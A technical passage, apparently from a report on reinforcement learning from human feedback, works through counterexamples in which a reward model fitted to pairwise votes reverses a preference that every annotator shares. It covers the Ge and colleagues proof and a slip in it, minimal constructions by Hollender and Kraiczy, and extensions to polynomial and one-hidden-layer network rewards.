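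### How close the two responses must be

The exact threshold for δ comes from looking at weights that tie c0 and c1. They satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, so we can write them as θ = (t, −t). The rewards of c0, c1, c2 and c3 are then 0, 0, 2t and 5t, whatever the value of δ. Along this line the loss is lowest where

4(σ(2t) − 2/3) + 10(σ(5t) − 2/3) + 3(σ(3t) − 2/3) = 0,

which gives t ≈ 0.178.

From that point, increase both weights by the same small amount h. This leaves the reward of c2 unchanged, raises that of c3 by h and raises that of c0 by 2δh. The loss changes at the rate

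2(σ(5t) − 2/3) + (σ(3t) − 2/3) − δ · (1 + 2(σ(2t) − 2/3) + 2(σ(5t) − 2/3)),

which is about 0.048 − 0.927δ per unit of h.

The first part of this rate comes from the third responses. At the tie, the model already gives c3 a 71% chance against c0 and against c1, which is more than the vote share of 67%. Raising the reward of c3 worsens these two fits and improves only one, the fit for c3 against c2, where the model's probability is 63%. The fit for the unanimous pair improves at the rate δ.

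If the total rate is positive, the loss rises as θ₁ + θ₂ increases and falls as it decreases. Since the loss is convex, no point where θ₁ + θ₂ is positive can then have a lower loss than the tie, so the minimum must lie where θ₁ + θ₂ is negative. A reversal therefore occurs whenever δ is below 0.048/0.927, or about 0.052. The distance between c0 and c1 is then less than about a nineteenth of the distance between c2 and c1.

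This range is narrow and requires two almost identical responses, but it widens if annotators compare the disputed pairs more often than the unanimous one. Suppose they compare every disputed pair five times as often, with the same 2-to-1 splits. The value of t does not change, because the unanimous pair adds a constant ln 2 per annotator everywhere on the line. The rate of change becomes about 0.242 − 0.637δ, and the threshold rises to about 0.38. At that value c0 is at (0.38, 0.38), so it is no longer almost identical to c1. If annotators compare the disputed pairs nine times as often, the reversal occurs for every δ below 1, the full range in which their rankings stay the same.

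Extra comparisons of the unanimous pair have the opposite effect. If annotators compare it five times as often as each disputed pair, the threshold falls to about 0.01. But the threshold never reaches zero, so for any fixed number of comparisons, a small enough δ still causes a reversal. The disputed pairs can dominate even if annotators compare every pair equally often, because a dataset can contain several similar versions of the same response. The general proof by Ge and colleagues relies on such near-duplicates.

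### The same sign change in ordinary regression

Statisticians have long known that a coefficient can change sign when a second, correlated variable enters a regression. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, discussed this as the "reversal paradox". Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, corrected part of their account and pointed out that, of the three kinds of suppression, only negative suppression involves a change of sign.

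Their formula for two explanatory variables makes the condition precise. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two variables with the outcome, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between them. With all variables standardised, the coefficient of the first variable in the joint regression is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ · r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

If all three correlations are positive and r₁ is smaller than r₂, this coefficient is negative exactly when r₁₂ is greater than r₁/r₂. In an example from Nickerson and Brown, two variables have correlations of 0.10 and 0.44 with the outcome and 0.60 with each other, which is greater than 0.10/0.44, or about 0.23. In the joint regression, the stronger variable has a coefficient of 0.59, and the weaker one has a coefficient of −0.26 despite its positive correlation with the outcome.

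The four-response example meets the same condition. The quadratic approximation is an ordinary least-squares regression without an intercept, in which the outcome for each pair is 4(p − 1/2) and the explanatory variables are the two feature differences. At δ = 0, the outcome is 2/3 for all five disputed pairs. If we reverse the sign of the second feature to make its correlations positive, r₁ is 0.913, r₂ is 0.944 and r₁₂ is 0.985. Since r₁/r₂ is 0.967, which is less than r₁₂, the first weight must be negative. Converting β₁ back to the original units gives −1/6, the same value as before.

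The difference between 0.967 and 0.985 is small, but dividing by 1 − r₁₂², which is only about 0.03, turns a small difference in the numerator into a substantial weight. Strong correlation therefore makes individual coefficients very sensitive to small changes in the data, which is why the unanimous pair can change the weights from (−0.165, −0.686) to (0.395, 0.128) when δ increases from 0 to only 0.10.

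The comparison with regression has limits. A negative coefficient in a regression can be correct, because it describes how the outcome varies with one variable when the other is fixed, and this can differ from the simple correlation between them. A reward model that only had to predict votes on pairs like c3 and c2 could use the weights (−0.165, −0.686) without harm, since they predict the majority's choice in every disputed pair. The weights fail on c0 and c1, which differ in a direction that the disputed pairs hardly cover. Annotators compared these two directly and agreed unanimously, but the fitted weights reverse their preference.

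## The six-response proof by Ge and colleagues

Ge and colleagues' counterexample has six responses instead of four, but its algebra is easier because one equation in one unknown gives the fitted weights. They first solve a problem with three responses, then add a near-copy of each and show that the near-copies hardly change the solution. All annotators agree on how to rank one response against its near-copy, but the solution ranks the two in the opposite order.

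### Three responses and two opposed rankings

The first three responses are

a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0).

A share p of the annotators, where 1/2 < p < 1, ranks these a, b, c from best to worst, and the rest rank them c, b, a. The annotators therefore disagree on all three pairs, splitting p to 1 − p on each.

The reward of c is zero whatever the weights are, so only the rewards of a and b matter. These can take any two values, because the weights

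θ₁ = r(a) − r(b) and θ₂ = 2r(b) − r(a)

produce them. We can therefore look for the best rewards first and convert them into weights afterwards.

Let g(x) be the Bradley–Terry loss per annotator on a pair in which the majority's choice has a reward x higher than the other response's. The loss on the three pairs is g(r(a) − r(b)) + g(r(b)) + g(r(a)).

For a fixed r(a), the lead of a over b and the lead of b over c add up to r(a), and both pairs have the same vote. Since g is strictly convex, an uneven split of this total gives a higher loss than an even one, so the best reward for b is half that of a. If we call b's reward s, the rewards of a, b and c are 2s, s and 0, and the weights are θ = (s, 0).

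It remains to find s. The loss is now 2g(s) + g(2s), and the derivative of g is, as before, σ(x) − p, so the minimum lies where

σ(s) + σ(2s) = 2p.

For p = 2/3, the solution is s ≈ 0.468. The model then predicts that a beats b with probability 61.5%, b beats c with the same probability, and a beats c with probability 71.8%. The two values average to two thirds, as the equation requires. A majority of 60% gives s ≈ 0.27, and one of 90% gives s ≈ 1.63. Every majority short of unanimity gives a positive, finite s, so the argument does not depend on the choice of two thirds.

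The second feature gets no weight, even though the majority may care about it a great deal. The best rewards and the values of the first feature (2, 1 and 0) are both evenly spaced, so the first feature alone can reproduce the best rewards. An annotator with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (1, 3) both rank the responses a, b, c, so they cast identical votes and the fit can't distinguish them.

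### A near-copy of each response

Ge and colleagues now add three responses close to the first three:

a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1), c′ = (−ε, δε).

Here ε and δ are numbers between 0 and 1, and ε will be small. Each near-copy has slightly less of the first feature than its original. Only c′ gains a little of the second feature.

The majority ranks the six responses, from best to worst,

a, a′, b, b′, c′, c,

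and the minority ranks them

c′, c, b′, b, a′, a.

Everyone prefers c′ to c. The other 14 pairs are disputed, again p to 1 − p.

Both groups are linear annotators. The minority wants as little of the first feature as possible, so weights of (−1, 0) produce its ranking. The majority likes the first feature, so it must value the second highly enough for a gain of δε in the second to outweigh a loss of ε in the first. Weights of (1, K) do this if K is greater than 1/δ. For example, with δ = 1/2, K = 3 and ε = 0.1, the majority's rewards for the six responses are 5, 4.9, 4, 3.9, 0.05 and 0.

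The majority prefers c′ because it has more of the second feature, while the minority prefers it because it has less of the first.

For the learned reward, the gap in this pair is

r(c′) − r(c) = ε · (δθ₂ − θ₁).

The model reverses the pair whenever θ₁ is greater than δθ₂. The weights (s, 0) from the three-response problem satisfy this condition. Ge and colleagues still have to show that the best fit for all six responses stays close enough to those weights for the condition to hold.

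### The loss when the copies coincide with the originals

At ε = 0, each copy has the same features as its original. Six responses form 15 pairs. The pair of a and b now occurs four times, as a with b, a with b′, a′ with b, and a′ with b′, and the same goes for the other two pairs of the original problem. That accounts for 12 pairs. The remaining three each consist of a response and its own copy. Their reward gap is zero for any weights, so each adds ln 2 per annotator. The total loss per annotator is therefore

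4 · (loss of the three-response problem) + 3 · ln 2.

Multiplying a function by 4 and adding a constant does not move its minimum, so the best weights are still (s, 0).

This is why the proof copies a and b as well as c. If only c had a copy, the comparisons with c would count twice and the comparison between a and b only once, so b would no longer be halfway between the other two. Choosing other positions for the responses can correct for this, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the construction to four responses.

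### Why a small shift keeps the reversal

At ε = 0, the responses c and c′ have equal rewards and nobody has a reason to prefer either, so there is no reversal. The proof needs an ε above zero at which the best weights still satisfy θ₁ > δθ₂.

Ge and colleagues get this from Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the solutions of an optimisation problem depend on its settings. Suppose that a loss varies continuously with both the weights and a setting such as ε, and that the weights are restricted to a fixed, closed and bounded region. The theorem then implies that when ε is near zero, any best weights are close to weights that are best at ε = 0. Some of the solutions at ε = 0 may disappear as soon as ε is no longer zero. In the Bradley–Terry case, the only solution at ε = 0 is (s, 0), so for small ε the best fit must be near that point.

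The theorem requires a bounded region, and the disputed pairs provide the bounds. With all weights at zero, the loss per annotator is 15 ln 2, or about 10.4. The reward gap between a and b is θ₁, and at p = 2/3 at least a third of the annotators disagree with the model however it ranks the two. The loss is therefore at least |θ₁|/3. If |θ₁| is above 31.2, the loss is higher than at zero weights, so the best fit cannot be there. The pair of b and c limits θ₁ + θ₂ in the same way. Neither limit depends on ε, because changing ε does not move a, b or c.

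A more elementary argument also works when the loss is convex and has a single best fit. At ε = 0, the loss everywhere on a small circle around (s, 0) is higher than at the centre by at least some fixed margin. A small enough ε changes the loss on the circle and at the centre by less than half that margin, so the loss is still higher on the circle. A convex function that is higher everywhere on a circle than at the circle's centre has its minimum inside the circle. For p = 2/3 and δ = 1/2, any circle with a radius below 0.42 lies entirely in the region where θ₁ > δθ₂, so the best fit puts c above c′.

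At ε = 0, among the weights that do not put c above c′, about (0.215, 0.431) gives the lowest loss on the 12 comparisons between different originals. That loss is about 7.758 per annotator, against 7.710 for the best weights overall. Avoiding the reversal therefore raises the loss on these comparisons by about 0.048, and this increase hardly changes when ε is small. But the reduction in loss from ranking c′ above c shrinks with ε, because the reward gap between them is proportional to ε. To reduce the loss on that pair by 0.048, the model would have to put c′ ahead by about 0.1. At ε = 0.01 this requires δθ₂ − θ₁ to be about 10, and weights of that size would greatly increase the loss on the disputed pairs.

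### How far apart c and c′ can be

The continuity argument shows that a small enough ε exists, but not how small it must be. The figures below are original calculations for p = 2/3 and δ = 1/2, using the exact Bradley–Terry loss with complete comparisons.

| ε | θ₁ | θ₂ | Reward of c′ minus reward of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.468 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.086 | −0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.309 | −0.046 |
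| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.517 | 0.022 |

At ε = 0.1 the model gives c′ a 49% chance of beating c, although every annotator preferred c′. As ε grows, the unanimous votes have more influence and shift weight from the first feature to the second. The two responses tie when ε is about 0.45, and above that the model ranks them correctly.

By then c′ is at about (−0.45, 0.22), half a unit from c, which is a little over a third of the distance between c and b. So the reversal does not strictly require near-duplicates. In the four-response example with complete comparisons, it disappeared once the gap between the unanimous responses exceeded about a nineteenth of the distance to the nearest third response. The range is wider here partly because the copies repeat each disputed comparison four times, while the unanimous comparison still occurs once per annotator.

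The second and third rows also show that both weights can be positive in a reversal. At ε = 0.3 the two weights are almost equal, which would not look odd on its own. They are wrong for this pair because the majority values the second feature at least twice as much as the first and the minority dislikes the first. Any average of the two groups' weight vectors would therefore have a second weight more than twice the first.

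### A slip in the published proof

The published proof contains an error in the weights it assigns to the majority. Ge and colleagues write that weights of (1, 1) produce the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and in a footnote they list the resulting rewards as

3, 3 − ε, 2, 2 − ε, (1 − δ)ε and 0.

The fifth of these has the wrong sign. Since c′ is at (−ε, δε), its reward under the weights (1, 1) is

1 · (−ε) + 1 · δε = −(1 − δ)ε,

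which is negative because δ is less than 1. With δ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, it is −0.05 and not 0.05. An annotator with these weights therefore ranks c above c′. The line also appears in the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper by Ge and colleagues.

The error affects the substance of the example. If the majority had the weights (1, 1), it would prefer c to c′ while the minority preferred c′ to c. No pair would then have a unanimous preference, and a fitted reward that put c first would match the majority's preference, so the example would have no bearing on Pareto optimality.

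The weights (1, K) with K > 1/δ repair it. They give the six responses rewards of

2 + K, 2 + K − ε, 1 + K, 1 + K − ε, (Kδ − 1)ε and 0.

These are in the required order. The second exceeds the third because ε is less than 1. The fourth exceeds the fifth if 1 + K is greater than Kδε, which holds because δε is also less than 1. The fifth is positive because Kδ is greater than 1.

The theorem still holds, and nothing else in the proof has to change. The loss depends on the annotators' votes, not their weights, so the calculations for the three-response problem, for ε = 0 and for small ε used only the two rankings. The majority's weights are needed only to show that a linear annotator can have the majority's ranking, and (1, K) does this.

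Nasipuri and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a footnote of their 2026 paper, noting that the proof contains an incorrect value of θ and that correcting it establishes the result. The footnote does not give the incorrect value or its correction, but the vector (1, 1) fits the description.

One can instead keep the weights (1, 1) and move c′. If δ is greater than 1, the reward of c′ under these weights is (δ − 1)ε, which is positive, so the majority prefers c′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses δ = 2 in its simulation, with ε = 0.01 and a majority of 60%, and explains that weights of (1, 1) require a δ above 1. Hollender and Kraiczy also keep (1, 1) when they retell the proof, but they leave the direction of the shift open and require only that both groups prefer c′, so their version avoids the problem.

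Moving c′ works for the Bradley–Terry loss because the second weight, θ₂, is exactly zero in the three-response problem, so δθ₂ is zero for any δ, including 2. For some other losses, the three-response problem has several best fits, some with a positive θ₂, and the general proof may need a small δ to ensure that θ₁ exceeds δθ₂ in all of them. The repair with (1, K) allows δ to be as small as necessary, so it covers every loss in the theorem.

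The survey's simulation gives some independent support for the repaired example. With exact votes, its settings lead to weights of about (0.26, 0.02), which put c ahead of c′ by only about 0.002. Sampling noise can easily hide such a small lead, so the Bradley–Terry fit reversed the pair in a larger share of runs as the number of comparisons rose, and in all thirty runs with 2,000 comparisons per pair.

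The simulated votes are noisier than those in the theorem, however, because the survey draws each label from a Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 50. If the scale multiplies the annotator's reward gap, as is usual, an annotator who prefers c′ to c by 0.01 chooses c′ only about 62% of the time. The simulated annotators therefore agree in their underlying preferences but not in their recorded votes. At ε = 0.01 this makes little difference, because even unanimous votes on this pair would barely affect the weights.

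### Which losses the theorem covers

Ge and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 3.1, for a class of losses. Let ℓ(x) be the loss on one comparison when the loser's reward exceeds the winner's by x. The theorem applies if ℓ can fall below ℓ(0), its value at a tie, and is either strictly convex or convex and nondecreasing. The Bradley–Terry loss and the exponential loss exp(x) are strictly convex and nondecreasing. The theorem also covers the hinge loss max(0, 1 + x), used in support vector machines, which is convex and nondecreasing but not strictly convex.

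The calculation is much the same for strictly convex losses that penalise the wrong order. The argument that b belongs halfway between a and c used only the shape of g, so the second weight is again zero and only s changes. For example, with the squared loss (1 + x)², a two-thirds majority gives weights of exactly (2/9, 0). This loss is not monotone, since it rises again when the winner is more than one unit ahead, but the theorem does not require strictly convex losses to be monotone.

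The hinge loss needs more care because parts of it are straight lines, so an uneven split can have a loss no higher than an even one. With a majority of 60%, every fit with r(a) = 1 and r(b) between 0 and 1 is optimal for the three-response problem. One of these fits has weights (0, 1), which rank c′ above c, and the unanimous votes could make it better than the others. With a majority of 75%, the only optimal fit is r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, which has weights (1, 0), and the proof works. The theorem's first lemma therefore claims only that a suitable majority p exists for each loss.

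Because the lemma doesn't specify the loss, Ge and colleagues can't solve the three-response problem exactly. Instead, they find a threshold w such that, in every best fit, a's reward is above w and b's is at most w. They choose p so that g is already rising at w. If a and b both had rewards above w, lowering both by the same amount would leave the gap between them unchanged and improve the fit to their comparisons with c. So b's reward can't exceed w, and a second condition on p keeps a's reward above it. For the Bradley–Terry loss with a two-thirds majority, any w between about 0.70 and 0.93 works, which agrees with the exact rewards of 0.94 for a and 0.47 for b. The first weight, r(a) − r(b), is therefore positive, and choosing a small enough δ completes the proof.

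The requirement that ℓ can fall below ℓ(0) excludes losses such as max(0, x), which is zero at a tie and never goes lower. With such a loss, setting every weight to zero is already optimal, so the fit does not determine a ranking. The theorem does cover losses that are lower when the loser is ahead than at a tie. These odd losses favour the wrong order directly, and Ge and colleagues handle them with two responses and a single annotator. The theorem covers only convex losses, which Ge and colleagues chose because they are practical to optimise.

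### The majority ranking in the same example

With the same six responses, the fitted reward violates a second requirement, which Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking orders every pair as a majority of annotators does, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, then the fitted reward must produce it.

In the example, everyone in the majority holds the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The weights (1, K) produce this ranking, so the fitted reward ought to produce it too. At ε = 0.1, however, the fitted reward ranks the responses a, a′, b, b′, c, c′. This matches the majority's ranking on 14 of the 15 pairs but reverses c′ and c, the only pair on which the minority agrees with the majority.

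This second failure does not depend on linear rewards. The free-score model can also override a majority, as Noothigattu and colleagues showed with their datasets. It can do so even when the comparisons are complete. Suppose three annotators rank a above b above c and two rank b above c above a. Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. But b wins seven comparisons in total and a wins six, so the free-score model puts b first.

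## The smallest counterexamples, and how they grow with richer reward functions

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses six responses, but with linear annotators, complete comparisons and weights of any size, the smallest counterexample has four responses, two features and three annotators. Two annotators are enough if there are three features and five responses. Hollender and Kraiczy published the four-response construction, a one-annotator example with bounded weights, and extensions to polynomials and neural networks. Unattributed arguments and figures below are this report's own calculations.

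### Why one feature or three responses are too few

With a single feature, a linear annotator can only prefer more of it or less of it, so annotators who agree on one pair of responses agree on every pair. If any pair is unanimous, the data therefore contain no disagreement, and the fit reproduces the common ranking. A reversal needs at least two features.

A counterexample also needs more than three responses. If three responses lie on one line in feature space, only their positions along the line matter, and the argument for a single feature applies again. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that if the three responses do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any differences between their scores. For example, with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two weights are the second and third responses' scores minus the first's. The linear model is then equivalent to the free-score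 model, so by the win-count proof it respects every unanimous preference.

The same reasoning gives a bound for any number of features d. The scores of d + 1 responses in general position are free, so a reversal among responses in general position needs at least d + 2 of them, or 4,098 for an embedding with 4,096 features. Fewer can be enough only if the responses lie in a lower-dimensional flat subset of the feature space, as four responses in a common plane do.

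### Four responses in two features

Hollender and Kraiczy reach the minimum of four by choosing the rewards before the features. The annotators and the votes are the same as in the earlier four-response example, and so is the unanimous pair,

c1 = (0, 0) and c0 = (δ, δ),

where δ is small and positive. Two annotators value only the first feature and one values only the second, so all three prefer c0 to c1, and they split 2 to 1 on every pair that involves c2 or c3.

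At δ = 0, with c0 and c1 both at a reward of zero, the rewards that best fit these votes are, as before, about 0.521 for c2 and 0.876 for c3. Hollender and Kraiczy now place each of these two responses at

(r + 1, −2r − 1),

where r is its best reward. This puts c2 at about (1.521, −2.041) and c3 at about (1.876, −2.752). Adding the two coordinates and changing the sign gives back r, so a linear reward with weights (−1, −1) assigns both responses exactly the rewards that fit best.

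No linear reward can have a lower loss, since these rewards are already the best possible when c0 and c1 are tied. The best weights are unique because the rewards of c2 and c3 determine both of them. When c0 moves slightly away from c1, the best weights stay near (−1, −1) by continuity. The reward is then about −2δ for c0 and zero for c1, although all three annotators prefer c0.

The reversal is more robust in the earlier example, with c2 at (1, −1) and c3 at (3, −2), where it lasts until δ is about 0.052. In the published coordinates, it disappears at about 0.013. The advantage of the published coordinates is that the limiting weights are known in advance, which makes the construction work for polynomials too.

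Hollender and Kraiczy prove the result for any majority share strictly between one half and one, not just two thirds, so a counterexample also exists when a hundred annotators split 51 to 49.

### Two annotators need a third feature

A single annotator cannot produce a reversal, because scaling up that annotator's own weights brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With two annotators, whether a reversal is possible depends on the number of features.

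With two features, the two annotators agree on everything if their weight vectors point in the same direction, and on nothing if the vectors point in opposite directions. Otherwise, we can use each annotator's own reward as a feature, which only changes the coordinates and gives the annotators weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the losing response's features from the winner's then gives two positive entries for every unanimous pair and two entries with opposite signs for every disputed pair.

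Each disputed pair has a vote of 1 to 1, so its error in the optimum condition is σ(θ · d) − 1/2. This error always has the same sign as θ · d, which means that we can write it as κ · (θ · d) for some positive number κ. Moving the unanimous pairs to the other side turns the optimum condition into

Mθ = s.

Here M is the sum of κ · d dᵀ over the disputed pairs, and s is the sum of (1 − σ(θ · d)) · d over the unanimous pairs. Both entries of s are positive. M has rows (A, −B) and (−B, C), where A, B and C are positive, because the two entries of each disputed difference have opposite signs. Solving for the weights gives

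θ₁ = (C · s₁ + B · s₂) / (AC − B²) and θ₂ = (B · s₁ + A · s₂) / (AC − B²).

The denominator is positive unless all the disputed differences are parallel, so both weights are positive. The fitted reward then ranks every unanimous pair correctly, and it would do so for any other pair of responses on which the two annotators agree. (M itself depends on θ, so these equations do not give the weights directly, but they do fix the signs.)

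If all the disputed differences are parallel, no finite optimum exists. The weights can grow without limit in the direction perpendicular to them, which keeps the disputed pairs tied and brings the loss on the unanimous pairs close to zero. A reversal would raise the loss by at least ln 2 per annotator, so fitting never produces one.

The proof depends on the equal split. With a vote of 2 to 1, the right-hand side gains a term (p − 1/2) · d for each disputed pair, where d points towards the majority's choice. Since d has a negative second entry, s can have one too, and the weights are then no longer guaranteed to be positive. Three is therefore the smallest number of annotators that can produce a reversal with two features.

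A third feature that neither annotator values removes the protection. Let the annotators have weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and consider the responses

e = (0, 0, 0), e′ = (ε, ε, −4ε), f = (2, −1, 0), g = (1, −2, 0), h = (−2, 1, 1),

where ε is small and positive. Both annotators prefer f to g and e′ to e. They disagree on the other eight pairs.

At ε = 0, the model can set the rewards of the four distinct responses freely relative to one another, because three features are enough to set three differences. The vote on every pair that involves h is 1 to 1, so the best reward for h is zero, the same as for e. The best rewards for f and g are about 0.412 and −0.412. The only weights that produce these rewards are (0.412, 0.412, 0.412).

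The third weight is positive even though nobody cares about the third feature. With only the first two weights, h would have a reward of −0.412, which is too low for its record. Since h is the only one of these responses with any of the third feature, the fit uses that feature to make up the difference. The near-copy e′ has slightly less of it than e does, and its reward is

0.412 · (ε + ε − 4ε) ≈ −0.82ε.

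So the model ranks e above e′, although both annotators prefer e′. By continuity, the reversal persists for small positive ε, up to about 0.04 when calculated with the exact loss.

The same construction works whenever the fit gives some weight to a feature that no annotator values. We duplicate a response, make the copy slightly better for every annotator, and shift it along the irrelevant feature until its learned reward falls below the original's. Five is also the fewest responses that can produce a reversal with two annotators. With four, the features do not constrain the scores unless the responses lie in a plane, in which case the problem reduces to that of two features.

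### One annotator is enough if the weights are bounded

The argument that a single annotator cannot produce a reversal assumes that the weights can grow. Hollender and Kraiczy show what happens when they cannot. Their annotator has weights (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and compares

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ).

The annotator's rewards for a, b and c are ε, 0 and δ(1 − ε), so the annotator ranks them a, c, b as long as δ is less than ε/(1 − ε). The learned weights must have length 1.

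When δ is tiny, c is almost at the same point as b. The comparison of a with c then costs nearly the same as the comparison of a with b, and the comparison of c with b costs nearly ln 2 whatever the weights are. The total loss approaches

2 ln(1 + exp(−θ₁)) + ln 2,

which depends only on the first weight. With a length of 1, the best choice is θ = (1, 0). The reward of c is δ(θ₂ − θ₁), or −δ at these weights, and so c falls below b. The pair that suffers is the one whose difference vector is short, as in the earlier numerical version of this example with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

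The fitted weight vector can be nearly perpendicular to the annotator's. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the annotator's vector points about 89 degrees away from the first axis, and the fitted vector points almost exactly along that axis.

How large would the weights have to be to prevent the reversal? Let L be the greatest length that θ may have. The order of b and c changes where the two weights are equal. The gradient of the loss at that point shows that the fit is correct only if

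L > √2 · ln(1 + 2/δ).

The required length is about 4.3 for δ = 0.1 and about 7.5 for δ = 0.01. It grows slowly as the two responses approach each other, but no fixed limit is enough for every δ. The length does not depend on ε, because ε affects only the annotator's ranking, which is the same for every ε in the permitted range.

Hollender and Kraiczy use this example to explain reversals among several annotators, whose disagreement implicitly limits the weights. They note that this holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and any other loss that is bounded below and grows without limit as the rejected response's lead in reward increases.

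An implicit limit on the weights is necessary for a reversal but not sufficient. With two features, two opposed annotators also limit the weights and leave short unanimous pairs with little influence, yet the fit never reverses such a pair. The disputed votes must also pull the weights towards a direction that ranks the unanimous pair wrongly. An uneven split or a feature that nobody values can cause this.

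### Polynomial rewards

If a linear reward can fail on four responses, a natural remedy is to use a more flexible function of the same features. A polynomial reward of degree k in two features x and y is a weighted sum of products of the features, which for degree 2 are x, y, x², xy and y². A constant term would add the same amount to every reward, so it makes no difference. The polynomial is therefore still linear in an expanded list of k(k + 3)/2 features, and its loss is still convex in the weights.

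The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not settle this case. Their proof relies on placing responses freely in the feature space, but in the expanded space a response's value of x determines its value of x², and a counterexample has to satisfy that constraint.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that counterexamples exist for every degree. Their Theorem 1 covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss. It needs only two original features and three annotators, with the same weights as in the four-response example. The annotators thus remain linear, and each annotator's own reward is one of the polynomials available to the fit. The number of responses is

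k(k + 1) + 2,

which is four for degree 1, eight for degree 2 and fourteen for degree 3.

The proof extends the four-response construction. It again starts with c0 and c1 at the same point and finds the best rewards when features impose no restriction. These rewards increase from c1 to c2, c3 and so on, following the majority's ranking. The proof then places the responses after c1 so that the function −x − y gives exactly those rewards.

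With degree 1, two well-placed responses besides the pair were enough to rule out any other function. A polynomial of higher degree could bend between them, match the same rewards and still slope upwards near c0 and c1. To prevent this, Hollender and Kraiczy put the responses on k parallel lines,

y = −2x + 1, y = −2x + 2, …, y = −2x + k,

with k + 1 responses on each. Suppose some other polynomial of degree k gave all the responses the same rewards. Subtract −x − y from it. The difference is zero at k + 1 points on each line, and a polynomial of degree k with k + 1 zeros on a line is zero along the whole line. A polynomial that is zero along k parallel lines is a constant multiplied by one linear factor for each line. But the difference must also be zero at the origin, where c1 is, and none of the lines passes through the origin. The constant is therefore zero, and −x − y is the only polynomial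 that fits best.

The rest of the argument works as before. Hollender and Kraiczy shift c0 to (δ, δ), with δ small enough that each of the best coefficients stays within 1/2 of its limiting value. The coefficients of x and y then stay below −1/2, so the reward of c0 is at most −δ plus terms of order δ². For small δ this is negative, and c1 therefore ranks above c0. A polynomial can also reproduce the two-thirds majority's ranking, so the same example violates pairwise majority consistency.

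### The smallest number of responses for each degree

The number of responses in the published counterexamples grows with the square of the degree, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not claim that it is the smallest possible. The minimum is k + 3.

No reversal is possible with k + 2 or fewer responses. If the responses all lie on one line, linear annotators who agree on one pair agree on every pair. If they do not, a polynomial of degree k can give them any scores. This is because, for each response, there is a polynomial of degree at most k that is zero at all the others but not at that one, and adding suitable multiples of these polynomials gives any scores. Each polynomial is a product of linear functions that are nonzero at the chosen response. There are at most k + 1 other responses, and one linear function can be zero at two of them if the chosen response is not on the line through those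 two. Such a pair exists because the responses do not all share a line. Each of the remaining responses, of which there are at most k − 1, takes one more factor, so k factors are enough. The model can therefore fit any scores, and it respects unanimity.

For degree 1, the four-response construction reaches the bound. For degree 2, five responses are enough, and only two annotators. Let the annotators have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the responses be

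(0, 0), (δ, δ), (1, 1), (1.1, 1.1) and (2, −2).

The annotators agree on every pair among the first four, since each annotator prefers more of both features, but they disagree on every pair that includes (2, −2).

At δ = 0 the best rewards are about 0 for the response at the origin, 1.54 for (1, 1), 2.75 for (1.1, 1.1) and 1.03 for (2, −2). A quadratic can produce all of them. Along the diagonal, where both features equal t, it has to be

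reward = −8.10t + 9.64t².

This curve starts at zero and falls before it rises. A response at (δ, δ), just above the origin, therefore has a negative reward, and the model ranks it below (0, 0) although both annotators prefer it. The reversal still occurs for δ up to about 0.06 when (δ, δ) is included in the comparisons as a separate response.

The cause is again that votes don't reflect how far apart the responses are. Both annotators prefer (1.1, 1.1) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), but the first pair is ten times closer together. To fit the votes, the reward has to rise by 1.21 over the short gap and by 1.54 over the long one. A quadratic that is zero at the origin and climbs this steeply near t = 1 must dip below zero in between.

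With two annotators, two features and an even split, a linear reward fitted to the same comparisons would rank all the unanimous pairs correctly. The quadratic reward reverses one here. It adds the features x², xy and y², which neither annotator values, so it has the same weakness as a linear reward with an irrelevant third feature.

A similar construction works for higher degrees. It has k responses on the diagonal beyond the near-copy of the origin, with the lowest two very close together, and one response, on which the annotators disagree, far off the diagonal. The polynomial must rise very steeply between the two close responses, and it has no coefficients left to keep it from falling before that rise, so the near-copy again has a negative reward. Including the origin and its near-copy, there are k + 3 responses.

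| Degree | Learned coefficients | Responses in the published proof | Smallest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 22 | 7 |
| 10 | 65 | 112 | 13 |

For polynomial rewards of degree 2 and above, the smallest counterexample has no more responses than the reward has coefficients. If those responses were in general position, the model could therefore give them any scores. The counterexamples work because most of their responses lie on one line, where a polynomial of degree k has only k adjustable coefficients. When the responses are in general position, a reversal needs at least two more responses than coefficients, as with any linear reward.

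### Neural networks with one hidden layer

Reward models in practice are neural networks, not polynomials. Hollender and Kraiczy mention only polynomial rewards in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, but a later revision adds a result for a simple kind of network (Theorem 3).

The network takes two features and computes

f(x, y) = β + α₁ · max(0, a₁x + b₁y + η₁) + … + α_w · max(0, a_wx + b_wy + η_w).

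Each of the w terms is a hidden unit with the rectified linear (ReLU) activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and w is the width of the network. All 4w + 1 parameters are learned. The function's graph looks like a sheet of paper with at most w straight creases, flat between them. With enough hidden units, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so networks seem a more promising remedy than low-degree polynomials.

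According to the theorem, for every network width of two or more, there is a finite bound on parameter size such that the best-fitting network within that bound reverses a unanimous preference in some dataset. Two features and three annotators are enough. The conditions on the loss are the same as for polynomials.

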